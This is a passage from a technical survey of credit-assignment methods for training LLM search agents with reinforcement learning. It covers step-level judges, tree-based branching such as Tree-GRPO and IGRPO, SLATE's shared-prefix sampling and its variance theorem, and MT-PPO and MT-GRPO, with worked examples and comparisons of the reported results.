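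In the human labels for CW-GRPO, all five steps from rollouts with one search passed both tests, while 24 of the 42 steps from rollouts with four or more searches failed at least one. Dividing credit equally among steps is therefore least accurate in long rollouts.

If the 54% for CriticSearch is the share of matching labels, the critic was hardly better than chance, yet it improved the 7B agent by 3 points. This is possibly because the critic's part of the advantage is never negative, so even inaccurate labels would reinforce searches a little, which might help keep training stable. Training with random labels would test this.

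### The cost of judging every step

Judging every step noticeably increases the time and computation needed for training, but not prohibitively. CW-GRPO took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge, while GRPO took 8.8 hours on four. That is 33% more time and 66% more GPU hours. In HiPRAG, answering the queries again without search and calling the judges took 42 of the 325 seconds in each training step, or 13%. The judges are OpenAI models, so calling them also costs money. Zhang and colleagues report that the critic in CriticSearch slightly increases training time and takes up additional memory.

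A smaller judge is often good enough. Wu and colleagues replaced both of their judges with 4-billion-parameter models, which agreed with people on 96.5% of needless searches and 92.5% of missing ones. The agent's accuracy fell only from 64.1 to 63.4. For SmartSearch, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their 3B judge on verdicts from Qwen3-32B, which agreed with people nearly 90% of the time. Using the larger model directly, for both judging and rewriting, raised average F1 by less than a point and took nearly five times as long per question.

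Even an accurate judge can only estimate what a step contributed. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge just to pick out the part of a rollout that may have mattered most, then runs the agent again from there to measure how much credit that part deserves.

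## Valuing a step by comparing alternative continuations

The most direct way to measure what a search contributed is to go back to that point in the rollout, let the agent continue several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four continuations after reading the Spears passage, but in only one of four after reading perfume reviews. Then the search that found the passage was better, regardless of how a judge might rate its wording. This method needs only the final answer as a label. Its drawback is the extra computation, since running four continuations after each of three searches adds 12 partial rollouts to every complete one.

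### ReasonRAG and short paths to the answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, did the sampling once, before training. Their method, ReasonRAG, dates from May 2025 and has three kinds of action: writing a query, extracting evidence from the results, and answering. For each question, GPT-4o builds a tree of alternative actions. The value of a partial rollout $y_{1:t}$ is the average score of $k$ continuations, with a discount for length:

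$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the F1 score of continuation $i$'s answer, $n_i$ is the total number of steps in that rollout, and $\alpha$ is at most 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a correct answer after three steps counts as 0.73 and one after five steps counts as 0.59. Suppose three of the four continuations from the Spears passage reach correct answers, after three, three and five steps, and the fourth reaches a wrong answer. The value is then (0.73 + 0.73 + 0.59 + 0)/4 = 0.51.

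Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree by favouring actions that have a high value or have rarely been tried. After each new action, it updates the values of the steps that led to that action.

Running every continuation to the end was too slow, so a judge model rates the unfinished rollout against the reference answer. One question asks which film's director died later, *Il Coraggio*'s or *Shark Monroe*'s. A first search that correctly identified the director of *Il Coraggio* scored 15 out of 100, partly because it ignored the other film. A first search that led the agent to name the wrong director for both films scored 5. A complete, correct rollout that opened with the same query as the first example scored 88, so the 15 is a poor estimate of the chance of success after that search. But ReasonRAG trains on comparisons between actions, and the judge ranked the better search higher.

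Zhang and colleagues started with 9,000 questions from PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. After filtering, they had 13,289 pairs of better and worse actions from 4,603 questions. They then trained the agent on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better action in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The agent runs no searches during this training.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ReasonRAG averaged 34.4% exact match on five question sets, and Search-R1 averaged 32.8%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that ReasonRAG used about 5,000 questions, while Search-R1 used 90,000. However, they ran Search-R1 from existing checkpoints with a different retriever and an expanded document collection. ReasonRAG also learned from actions that GPT-4o had written.

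They also trained the ReasonRAG workflow in other ways, which gives a closer comparison.

| Training | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0 |
| Imitating the preferred actions | 23.9 |
| Final-answer reward, 5,000 questions | 21.3 |
| Final-answer reward, 10,000 questions | 32.0 |
| Preference pairs (ReasonRAG) | 34.5 |

Imitation also used GPT-4o's preferred actions, so access to a stronger model's text doesn't explain the result by itself. The contrast with worse actions seems to matter. The final-answer runs are harder to interpret. With 5,000 questions the agent did slightly worse than with no training, and with 10,000 it improved by 10 points. The shorter run probably ended before training began to help, and a run with 20,000 questions might have closed the remaining gap.

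### Tree-GRPO and sibling branches

ReasonRAG's pairs stay the same as the agent improves. Tree-GRPO, from *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025), builds its trees during training from the agent's own steps. The agent first writes $M$ complete rollouts, each the start of a tree. Tree-GRPO then picks $N$ random steps in each tree, and the agent writes a new continuation from each. After $L$ rounds of branching, there are $M(LN+1)$ rollouts.

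A branch starts halfway through a rollout on average, so it uses about half the budget of a complete rollout. The total budget is therefore about $M(1 + LN/2)$ complete rollouts. (The formula in the paper omits $M$ from the second term, but the stated budgets include it.) With $M = N = 2$ and $L = 1$, this produces six rollouts with the budget of four complete ones.

Tree-GRPO uses only final-answer rewards. It normalizes each rollout's reward once within its tree and once across all trees, then adds the two results. For example, suppose the rollouts that answered McComb and Kentwood branch from the same first search in one tree, and a second tree contains two wrong answers.

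| | Within tree | Across trees | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| McComb rollout | +0.71 | +1.5 | +2.21 |
| Kentwood rollout | −0.71 | −0.5 | −1.21 |

The second search in the McComb rollout gets +2.21, and the second search in the Kentwood rollout gets −1.21. The first search belongs to both rollouts, so it gets both values, which sum to +1.0 if we ignore the adjustment for length. The within-tree parts cancel for this search because comparing rollouts that share it gives no information about it. Branching ensures that some rollouts share their early steps, whereas in plain GRPO this happens only if two rollouts open with the same query by chance.

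Ji and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the within-tree update has the same form as DPO applied to steps. If $p$ is the probability of success from a branching point, the gradient is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\nabla\log p - \nabla\log(1-p)\big]$$

DPO has the same bracketed term with a different weight. But this expression simplifies to $\nabla p$, the gradient of the success probability, which final-answer training already follows. The equivalence therefore links two methods but doesn't show that branching adds a new training objective.

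With a 3B model and a budget of four rollouts per question, average exact match on the four multi-hop sets was 31.8 for GRPO and 36.8 for Tree-GRPO. When Ji and colleagues used only the comparison across trees, the score was 33.8. So about 2 of the 5 points came from getting more rollouts with the same compute, and 3 came from comparing rollouts within a tree. Using only the within-tree comparison made training collapse, because three rollouts per tree are too few for a reliable baseline. With seven rollouts per tree, it worked and scored 34.6.

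Branching helped most when rollouts were scarce. With a budget of two rollouts, GRPO scored 14.9 and Tree-GRPO 31.6. With a budget of 16, GRPO scored 33.9 and Tree-GRPO up to 37.3. With a 7B model and a budget of four, the gain was only 1.4 points. Branching also helped less on single-hop questions, because most rollouts on them have one search and an answer, which leaves little room to branch.

### GiGPO and states that recur by chance

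Rollouts of the same task sometimes reach the same state without planned branching. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these coincidences to compare steps. Its method, GiGPO, samples an ordinary GRPO group and sorts the steps into sets that started from identical states. It computes each step's return as the sum of later rewards, discounted by $\gamma$ per step. It then normalizes the returns within each set and adds the result to the usual rollout advantage.

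In an example from a simulated online shop, an agent on a results page clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In another rollout, the agent clicks "next page" from the same results page and never finds the item. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the purchase immediately follows the click on the right item, the returns are 0.73 for clicking the wrong item, 0.9 for clicking the right item and 0 for clicking "next page". Subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.19, +0.36 and −0.54. The wrong click still has a positive advantage because the agent recovered, but it is smaller than the right click's.

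Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO in the WebShop shopping environment and in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With a 1.5B model and three runs per method, the success rate rose from 56.8% with GRPO to 67.4% with GiGPO in WebShop, and from 72.8% to 86.1% in ALFWorld. The GiGPO figures are for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Matching states and computing the extra advantages added 0.54 seconds to an update of about 363 seconds.

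In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred. States are harder to match in search, because each one includes everything the agent has written and read. Rollouts start with the same question, but their texts usually differ after the first query. If two rollouts find the Spears passage with different queries, exact matching treats them as unrelated. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the missing part as a function that determines whether two states mean the same thing. A strict rule finds few matches, and if there are none, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. A loose rule might group an agent that has read the Spears passage with one that has only read perfume reviews.

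### How SLATE samples and scores candidates

*Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Samarinas, Chang and Zamani, February 2026) introduces SLATE. At every step, the agent writes $k$ candidates for the next step from the same prefix, and a judge scores them immediately, so SLATE doesn't need to wait for states to recur or run the alternatives to the end. An earlier method, MT-GRPO, also samples several actions from the same state. According to *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword*, MT-GRPO scores them with simple checks, such as whether the retrieved text contains the answer.

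In SLATE, a candidate consists of reasoning followed by either a query or a final answer. The judge, Gemma3-27B, outputs an explanation of its verdict and then two scores, each −1, 0 or +1.

The reasoning score depends on whether the reasoning is relevant, clear, specific and faithful to the text so far, and whether it makes progress. The query score depends on whether the query is relevant, specific, suitable for a search engine, consistent with the reasoning and new. The judge scores the query before any search runs. Its prompt lists "singer", "perfume" and "city" as examples of queries that should score −1. For a final answer, the second score is +1 if the answer matches the reference answer in meaning, 0 if it is partly correct and −1 if it is wrong.

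The reward for a search candidate is the sum of its two scores. An answer candidate also gets a bonus for finishing early:

$$r_t = r_{\text{think}} + r_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{B-t}{B}$$

Samarinas and colleagues allow $B = 4$ steps and set $\lambda = 0.1$, so the bonus falls from 0.075 at the first step to 0 at the fourth. SLATE then normalizes the rewards of the $k$ candidates, as GRPO does for complete rollouts.

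SLATE continues the rollout with one candidate, drawn with probability proportional to $e^{\hat A/\eta}$, where $\hat A$ is the candidate's advantage and $\eta = 0.7$. Only this candidate's search runs. Always choosing the best candidate would be simpler but would explore less. The agent learns from all $k$ candidates, including the discarded ones.

Here is how this might look at the second step of the Curious question, after the agent has read the Spears passage. The scores are invented.

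| Candidate | Reasoning | Query or answer | Reward | Advantage | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search "Britney Spears birthplace" | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.12 | 44% |
| Search "Britney Spears city of birth" | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.12 | 44% |
| Search "Britney Spears" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 | 7% |
| Answer "Kentwood, Louisiana" | 0 | −1 | −0.95 | −0.73 | 3% |
| Search "Curious fragrance information" again | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.39 | 1% |

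Normalization can give the small finishing bonus a large effect. Suppose four good searches earn 2 each and a correct answer at the second step earns 2.05. The advantages are then −0.5 for each search and +2 for the answer. This is reasonable if the agent has already found the answer, but it also rewards a lucky guess over checking.

### The variance theorem

Samarinas and colleagues prove that sharing a prefix makes advantages less noisy. The theorem assumes that a rollout's total reward $R$ is the sum of its step rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$, and compares two estimators, neither of which divides by the standard deviation. One samples $G$ complete rollouts and subtracts the group's mean total reward from each $R$. The other fixes the prefix $\tau_{<t}$, samples $k = G$ candidates for step $t$, and subtracts their mean reward from each $r_t$.

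Let $F_t$ be the sum of the rewards after step $t$. Suppose that, for any prefix, the covariance of $r_t$ and $F_t$ is not negative, so that a higher reward now doesn't tend to go with lower rewards later. Then the shared-prefix advantage has, on average over prefixes, no more variance than the full-rollout advantage. Suppose also that step rewards are independent given the prefix and that their average variance is about the same at every step. Then the bound is $T$ times stronger:

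$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_{<t}}\big[\text{Var}(\hat A_t \mid \tau_{<t})\big] \le \frac{1}{T}\,\text{Var}(\hat A)$$

For the proof, note that subtracting the mean of $G$ samples multiplies the variance by $1 - 1/G$ in both cases, so it is enough to compare $r_t$ with $R$. Once the prefix is fixed, the earlier rewards are a constant, and the rest of $R$ is $r_t + F_t$. Therefore

$$\text{Var}(R \mid \tau_{<t}) = \text{Var}(r_t \mid \tau_{<t}) + \text{Var}(F_t \mid \tau_{<t}) + 2\,\text{Cov}(r_t, F_t \mid \tau_{<t}) \ge \text{Var}(r_t \mid \tau_{<t})$$

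The overall variance of $R$ also includes differences between prefixes, so it is at least as large as the average of the left side, which proves the weaker bound. For the stronger bound, the variance of $R$ is at least the sum of the average variances of the $T$ step rewards. If these are all about equal, each is at most $1/T$ of the variance of $R$.

Rewards at different steps are unlikely to be independent in a multi-hop search, because a good first query makes later rewards more likely. The result doesn't require independence, since the covariance assumption is enough to ensure that the cross terms in the sum aren't negative. But that assumption can also fail, because a correct answer earns a high reward and ends the rollout, while a mediocre search leaves more steps in which to earn rewards.

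### What the lower variance costs

The advantage computed from a complete rollout reflects everything that happens after a step, while SLATE credits the step only with its immediate reward. Samarinas and colleagues acknowledge that this is a trade-off between bias and variance.

For example, "Britney Spears hometown" and "Britney Spears birthplace" are both clear, specific queries, so the judge might give both the full reward of 2. If the first leads to the page about Kentwood and the second to the page about McComb, an agent trained on final-answer rewards would eventually learn to prefer the second. An agent trained with SLATE wouldn't learn this from any number of samples, because what happens after a query never changes its score. SLATE uses the judge's opinion in place of those consequences, and the theorem doesn't cover how accurate that opinion is.

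The theorem also leaves out the division by the standard deviation that SLATE uses in training. This division gives the advantages in every untied group the same spread, in SLATE as in GRPO, so the proven reduction doesn't carry over directly. With SLATE, a larger share of that spread could still reflect the quality of the step rather than luck elsewhere in the rollout.

### SLATE's results

With the 7B base model, SLATE averaged 0.461 exact match on the seven question sets, compared with 0.431 for Search-R1. With the 3B model, SLATE averaged 0.396 and Search-R1 0.303. The 7B gains were largest on Bamboogle (6.2 points) and MuSiQue (5.1), and smaller on the single-hop sets (1.3 to 1.9).

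Both Search-R1 averages match the ones Jin and colleagues published for PPO, so SLATE and Search-R1 were not trained under identical conditions. The 3B baseline is also weak. It scored 0.049 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.216 for SLATE, and its average is well below that of the 3B GRPO baseline in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment*. Much of the 9-point gain could therefore come from the choice of baseline.

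The ablation tests the judge and the sampling separately. On the four multi-hop sets at 7B, Search-R1 averaged 0.361 and SLATE averaged 0.401. Complete rollouts with the judge's scores averaged 0.390, so the shared prefixes, which the theorem is about, added only about 0.01. Two versions that kept the shared prefixes but replaced the judge with exact match scored 0.377 and 0.368. These lower scores make sense because exact match can't score a candidate that searches, so there is little to compare until the agent answers.

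The number of candidates mattered about as much as the design. The average scores were 0.373, 0.393, 0.401 and 0.399 with $k$ = 1, 3, 5 and 7 candidates per step. Samarinas and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that $G/T$ candidates per step are enough to match the variance of $G$ complete rollouts. For five rollouts of four steps, that is about one candidate per step, but a single candidate cannot be compared with anything, and $k = 1$ gave the lowest score.

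### IGRPO spends more on promising branches

Tree-GRPO picks its branching points at random, so it spends as much on a page of perfume reviews as on the Spears passage. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, use the likelihood of the reference answer, the basis of IGPO's reward, to decide where to branch. Their method, IGRPO, from July 2026, computes a score $s(h)$ for each partial rollout $h$, which is the average probability of the answer's tokens (a geometric mean). The value of $h$ is the mean of this score and its increase since the previous step:

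$$\text{val}(h) = \frac{s(h) + [s(h) - s(\text{parent}(h))]}{2}$$

At each stage, the program draws five partial rollouts to extend by one step, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\gamma\,\text{val}(h)}$ and $\gamma = 1$. After the first stage, it extends each one at most twice per stage to keep the rollouts varied. Suppose the score starts at 0.2, and one search raises it to 0.6 while another lowers it to 0.15. Their values are 0.5 and 0.05, so the program mildly prefers the better branch, picking it 61% of the time.

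Zhang and colleagues prove that with unlimited draws at every stage, the probability of sampling a rollout $o$ is proportional to $\pi_\theta(o)\,e^{\gamma V(o)}$, where $V(o)$ is the sum of the values along the rollout. They treat this distribution as a teacher for the agent. With five draws per stage, training only approximates it. The rollouts also don't represent what the agent would do without the reference answer, and the update doesn't correct for this.

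IGRPO still applies the advantage to whole rollouts, so it changes which rollouts the agent learns from but not how credit is divided within them. Across seven question sets, it averaged 39.9% exact match with the 3B model and 44.6% with the 7B model, compared with 37.0% and 42.8% for GiGPO, the best baseline. With $\gamma = 0$, which makes the branching random, IGRPO's 3B average fell to 35.5%.

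IGRPO also rewards partial rollouts that never get picked again, based on their last likelihood score, and this mattered almost as much. Giving them 0 instead lowered the 3B average to 36.9%, about the same as GiGPO. The gain therefore depends on rewarding unfinished rollouts for progress as well as on choosing better branches.

The budget comparison is also close. On the multi-hop sets, IGRPO averaged 31.3% with five draws per stage. IGPO averaged 28.1% with five rollouts and 30.4% with six, so one extra rollout closed most of the gap.

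### What the alternatives cost

The next table shows the work for one question if every complete rollout has three searches and an answer. The language model's work depends mostly on the number of generated steps, but the number of searches matters more when the agent uses a paid search engine.

| Method | Steps generated | Searches run | Extra scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 5 rollouts | 20 | 15 | None |
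| GiGPO, 5 rollouts | 20 | 15 | Matching states |
| Tree-GRPO, 6 rollouts from 2 trees | 16 | 10 | None |
| SLATE, 5 candidates per step | 20 | 3 | 40 judge scores |
| IGRPO, 5 draws per stage | 20 | 15 | 16 likelihood scores |

The Tree-GRPO figures are averages because they depend on where the branches start. SLATE runs far fewer searches than the others because its judge scores queries without seeing their results, so the judge can't tell a well-written query that finds the answer from one that finds nothing. SLATE also needs a 27-billion-parameter judge throughout training.

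IGRPO's updates took 443 seconds, compared with 369 for IGPO, and 40 seconds of the difference went into computing likelihoods. Its trained agent averaged 1.94 searches per MuSiQue question, compared with 2.39 for IGPO and 2.43 for Tree-GRPO. ReasonRAG doesn't fit in the table because it builds its trees once and can reuse the pairs for other models. Zhang and colleagues list the time needed to collect the pairs as a limitation. Their comparison of training speed counts hours on four GPUs, which wouldn't include GPT-4o's work on the trees.

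## How step rewards enter PPO and GRPO updates

A step score affects a PPO or GRPO update only after a formula converts it into advantages for particular tokens. The credit can go to the scored query, to everything the agent wrote up to that point, or to the whole rollout, including the final answer, so the same scores can train different behaviour.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first posted in May 2025) compares three ways of rewarding an agent. In the first, the agent gets only a final-answer reward. In the second, the program saves up step rewards and adds them to the final-answer reward. In the third, the agent gets each step reward at the end of the step that earned it. The paper derives a PPO method and a GRPO method for each.

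### Following a step reward through PPO

The PPO method that pays each step separately is called MT-PPO. It places the reward for a step on the step's last token, and the final-answer reward on the last token of the rollout. The prediction errors in generalized advantage estimation become

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} R^O - V(s_t) & \text{at the last token of the rollout}\\ R_k + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) & \text{at the last token of step } k\\ \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) & \text{at all other tokens}\end{cases}$$

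where $R_k$ is the reward for step $k$ and $R^O$ is the final-answer reward. Wei and colleagues set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, as Search-R1 does. The advantage of a token is then the sum of all rewards from that token onwards, minus the value model's prediction of that sum. A step reward therefore counts for the tokens of its own step and of all earlier steps, but not for later ones.

Their step rewards come from a judge model, GPT-oss-120B, which has the reference answer. A search gets 0.1 for correct format or −0.2 for incorrect format. It gets another 0.3 if it finds useful information. The judge then subtracts 0.1 for every search so far, including the current one. In the Kentwood rollout, the search that found Britney Spears would get 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the search that led to the wrong town would get 0.1 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.1. The wrong answer gets 0. The rewards from the first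 search onwards add up to 0.2, and those from the second search onwards add up to −0.1.

In the earlier PPO example, the value model predicted 0.3 before the first search and 0.7 once the agent had read the Spears passage. With step rewards, the value model has to predict those rewards too. Suppose it predicts another 0.1 from them at both points, which raises its predictions to 0.4 and 0.8.

| | Final-answer reward only | With step rewards |
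|---|---|---|
| Advantage of first search | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |
| Advantage of second search | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 | −0.1 − 0.8 = −0.9 |

The step rewards raise the good search's advantage and lower the bad one's, but the good search's advantage is still negative. With $\lambda = 0$, it would be 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.7, if the value model's predictions can be trusted.

If the program holds the step rewards until the end, every token is followed by the same total of 0.2. With an accurate value model, the advantages would stay the same. Once the first search has earned its 0.3, the model would add 0.3 to its next prediction, making it 1.1 instead of 0.8, and the second search's advantage would still be 0.2 − 1.1 = −0.9. But the model would have to infer from the text what the earlier searches had earned. If it kept predicting 0.8, the second search's advantage would be only −0.6,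 because the first search's reward would count in its favour. So in PPO, the main benefit of giving each reward when the agent earns it is that the value model has less to infer.

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe another difficulty for the value model. While the agent writes, each state differs from the last by one token, but when a search ends, a whole block of retrieved text is added at once. They argue that a value model trained on both kinds of change drifts towards an average and becomes less accurate.

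Turn-PPO treats everything the agent writes in one step as a single action. The value model makes one prediction per step, after the retrieved text has arrived, and every token the agent writes in that step gets the same advantage. This needs no extra computation.

Applying $\lambda$ once per step instead of once per token also makes values below 1 more practical. With $\lambda = 0.95$ applied at every token, a reward at the end of a 100-token step reaches the first token with a weight of only 0.6%, and the rest of the credit depends on the value model. With $\lambda$ applied once per step, the reward reaches the previous step with a weight of 95%. Li and colleagues tested Turn-PPO on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but not on search questions.

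### What MT-PPO achieved

Wei and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table gives averages over the seven question sets.

| Method | Exact match | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, final-answer reward only | 0.432 | 0.895 |
| PPO, step rewards paid at the end | 0.429 | – |
| MT-PPO | 0.447 | 0.999 |

The 0.429 seems to be an error, since the seven scores listed for that method average 0.419. MT-PPO scores 1.5 points higher than PPO trained with only a final-answer reward. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match rose from 0.382 to 0.424, while no other dataset improved by more than 1.8 points.

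The methods in the table were trained under different conditions. The first row is the public Search-R1 model. The scores in the second row come from an earlier paper that used a different step reward, a rule-based check of whether the search results contained the answer.

Some of the gain may also come from formatting, which the judge rewards at every step. Search-R1 followed the format least often on 2WikiMultiHopQA, in 80.6% of outputs, and MT-PPO gained the most on that dataset.

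The training curves are better evidence, because Wei and colleagues ran each method five times. MT-PPO learned faster in the first 100 updates and kept improving. The other two methods varied widely between runs and sometimes got worse, especially on HotpotQA. With no penalty for searching, the number of searches became erratic, and with a penalty of 0.3 per search instead of 0.1, accuracy fell.

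Sokoban gives a cleaner test of when to give the rewards. The agent has to push a box onto a target and can't pull it back, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent earned rewards for placing the box and for correct format. After PPO training, it solved 38.3% of puzzles with only the final reward, 50.8% with all rewards given at the end, and 65.6% with rewards given each turn. With a perfect value model, the last two figures should have been about the same, so the gap suggests that real value models do track earlier rewards poorly.

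Wei and colleagues also tried splitting each rollout into steps and training on each step as an independent example. Average exact match was 0.335 with only final-answer rewards and fell to 0.293 with step rewards, even though the agents often earned high step rewards. A likely reason for the drop is that a search no longer gets credit for what it makes possible later.

### Three places for step scores in GRPO

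GRPO has no value model, so it has to turn a step score into an advantage by comparing rollouts. Let $r_i$ be the final-answer reward of rollout $i$ and $e_{i,t}$ the score of its step $t$. Let $z$ be GRPO's normalization within a group and $w$ the weight of the step scores.

One option, total credit, adds the step scores to the final-answer reward before normalizing. Every token in the rollout then gets the same advantage:

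$$A_i = z(R)_i, \qquad R_i = r_i + w\sum_t e_{i,t}$$

Local credit leaves the final-answer advantage alone and compares step $t$ with step $t$ of the other rollouts. The result goes only to the query that earned it:

$$A_{i,t} = z(r)_i + w\, z(e_{\cdot,t})_i$$

Future credit first passes later scores back to each step, with a discount $\gamma$ for every step in between:

$$G_{i,t} = \sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\, e_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,t} = z(r)_i + w\, z(G_{\cdot,t})_i$$

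Suppose a question has two gold passages, each worth 0.5. Four rollouts each run two searches, and all four give wrong answers. They end with evidence coverage of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the two that end at 0.5 found their passage on different searches. The table shows the credit for the first and second search, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The local and future columns show credit before weighting.

| Scores of the two searches | Total credit | Local credit | Future credit |
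|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.5 | +1.22, +1.22 | +0.87, +0.87 | +1.22, +0.87 |
| 0.5, then 0 | 0, 0 | +0.87, −0.87 | +0.06, −0.87 |
| 0, then 0.5 | 0, 0 | −0.87, +0.87 | −0.06, +0.87 |
| 0, then 0 | −1.22, −1.22 | −0.87, −0.87 | −1.22, −0.87 |

With total credit, the two rollouts that found one passage contribute nothing to the update, because their good and bad searches cancel out. The rollout that found both passages gets +1.22 on every token, including its wrong answer, so the update makes that answer more likely. Local credit rewards exactly the searches that found a passage.

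Local and future credit differ most for searches that find nothing themselves. In the third rollout, the first search gets −0.87 from local credit but only −0.06 from future credit. The local penalty is too harsh if that search turned up a name that made the second query possible, but the future penalty is too lenient if the search was a waste.

*EG-GRPO* uses future credit and credits each required fact to the first step that finds support for it. It normalizes a step's discounted sum against other steps at which the agent had already found the same facts. Otherwise, early searches would look better simply because more evidence was left to find. If too few steps match, it compares steps with the same number of known facts, and if there are still too few, it compares all steps for the question. It limits the size of the normalized value before adding it to the final-answer advantage.

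With a 4-billion-parameter model, EG-GRPO beat GRPO on five hard web-search benchmarks. The GAIA score rose from 34.8 to 45.9, and the BrowseComp score rose from 6.7 to 8.0.

In other methods, the step scores only adjust the final-answer advantage. CW-GRPO does this by redistributing the advantage within successful rollouts. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) rewards newly retrieved and newly cited entities. According to Huang and colleagues, it multiplies this credit by the absolute size of the final-answer advantage. This keeps the step scores from dominating the update, but when all rollouts in a group get the same final-answer reward, the advantage is zero and the step scores have no effect. The method adds about 1% to GRPO's training time.

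### MT-GRPO and the cost of sampling at every step

Wei and colleagues normalize first and pass the results back afterwards. At each step of their GRPO method, MT-GRPO, the agent writes $G$ alternatives from the same state, and the program compares their step rewards with one another. In a rollout of $K$ steps, with the answer as the last one, the advantage of step $k$ is

$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\gamma^{\,l-k} A^I_{i,l} + \gamma^{\,K-k} A^O_i$$

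where $A^I_{i,l}$ is the normalized reward of step $l$ and $A^O_i$ is the normalized final-answer reward. The discount applies to the final answer too. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and four steps, the first search gets 73% of the final-answer advantage and the answer itself gets all of it.

Every alternative needs its own continuations, so the number of rollouts grows to $G^{K-1}$. Five alternatives at each of three searches, followed by an answer, would take 125 rollouts per question. All rollouts also need the same number of steps, which doesn't suit questions that may need one search or four. SLATE avoids this growth by continuing only one of the alternatives.

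Wei and colleagues therefore tested MT-GRPO on a short task in which the agent searched Wikipedia once and then answered a TriviaQA question. A valid search earned 0.2, and results that contained the answer earned another 0.5. The table gives the validation results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the search rewards converted to percentages.

| Reward in GRPO | Answer in search results | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
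| Final answer only | 0% | 0% |
| Search rewards added to the total | 74% | 33% |
| MT-GRPO | 79% | 50% |

With only a final-answer reward, the agent stopped making valid searches, so that row isn't a useful baseline. Of the other two methods, MT-GRPO found the answer in only slightly more of its searches but answered far more questions correctly.

Most of the improvement was therefore in the answers, not the searches. This fits the problem shown in the table of four rollouts, where adding search rewards to the total gives a wrong answer some of the credit for the good search before it. In MT-GRPO, the credit for answer tokens depends only on rewards for the answer.

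### Why the weight of a bonus cancels out

Designers usually give step scores a small weight so that the final answer stays more important, but under total credit, that weight has no effect in a tied group.

Take the group with coverage 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 again. With a weight of 1, the standard deviation of the totals is 0.41, and the best rollout gets 0.5/0.41 = +1.22. With a weight of 0.25, the bonuses shrink to 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and 0, but the standard deviation shrinks to 0.10, so the best rollout still gets +1.22. Huang and colleagues show this in general. If all final-answer rewards equal $c$ and $I_i$ is the sum of the step scores in rollout $i$, then

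$$z(c + wI)_i = \frac{I_i - \bar I}{s_I + \epsilon/w}$$

where $\bar I$ and $s_I$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sums, and $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight appears only next to $\epsilon$, so it doesn't matter unless it is close to zero.

In a mixed group, the weight keeps the coverage bonus a small correction, as intended, whereas in a tied group the bonus determines the entire update. If the rollout that found both passages answers correctly and the others don't, the final-answer reward alone gives advantages of 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Adding coverage with a weight of 0.25 changes them to 1.49, −0.43, −0.43 and −0.64.

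Normalization also hides how large the differences in reward are. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two rollouts that can each earn two rewards of 1. If one earns nothing, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are ±0.5 for one reward and ±1 for both, but when Liu and colleagues trained a tool-using agent this way, it never learned the required format.

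GDPO, the solution from Liu and colleagues, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives ±1.41 when one rollout earns both rewards. IGPO also normalizes its two kinds of reward separately. A weight applied after normalization does control the size of the step credit. With local credit, for example, a weight of 0.1 in a tied group gives a tenth of the update. GDPO did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it on search.

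Normalization can also magnify meaningless differences. If four rollouts had scores of 0.51, 0.505, 0.505 and 0.50, the best would again get +1.22. ECA (Wang et al.) prevents this by never dividing by less than 0.25.

### Huang and colleagues' comparison

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues published an experiment that varied what the step score measures and where the credit goes. They trained Qwen3-4B on the 14,000 questions they had built from Wikidata and Wikipedia. Of these, 8,200 had three or four hops and 2,500 had one. All 13 training conditions used the same questions, search engine and training budget, with five rollouts per question and the answer's F1 score as the final reward.

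Each question comes with a list of sub-questions and the passages that answer them. Huang and colleagues used these to define three signals. Evidence coverage is the share of sub-questions for which the agent has retrieved all the supporting passages. Coverage with prerequisites counts a sub-question only if the ones it depends on also count. Answer match becomes 1 once any retrieved document contains the reference answer. It doesn't require passage labels.

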